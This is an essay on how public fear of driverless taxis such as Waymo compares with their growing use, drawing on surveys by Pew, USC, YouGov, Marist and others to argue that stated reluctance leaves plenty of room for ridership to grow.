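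The share of people who fear a technology is a poor predictor of how fast its use will grow. Seven in ten Americans told Pew they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, but rides still increased tenfold. A taxi service can grow without winning over most people. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 9% of residents considered driverless vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport in a 2026 survey by the University of Southern California. Yet 5% had used a driverless service in the past year, which is enough for a substantial business, though well below the 28% who had used Uber or Lyft.

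People may also be weighing other fears. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 21% of women in the same survey rated driverless rides as safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for rides with a driver. A woman who thinks a driverless car is more likely to crash could still prefer one late at night.

Opinion and use can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of the company worsened in 2026 while more of them would consider using it. According to the title of Quinnipiac's March poll on AI, which Roser cites, Americans' use of AI was increasing while their views of it soured. The people whose views worsened need not be the same people whose use or interest grew. As a product becomes more widely available, people who were always willing to use it get their first chance, and people who were always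 going to dislike it become aware of it.

Stated reluctance to ride in self-driving taxis may matter more later, when it could limit the number of riders. In July 2025, 56% of adults in the Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) said they were unlikely to try one if it were available. In AAA's survey that year, 53% of drivers said they would not choose to ride in one, according to eDriving. Fewer people would buy or lease a driverless car than ride in one, with 19% willing to do so in UPI's *Gallup*. If the reluctant majority in the Marist poll meant what they said, up to 44% of adults might take a robotaxi. About 5% have done so, so the number of riders could grow nearly ninefold before companies had to persuade anyone who now says they are unlikely to try one.
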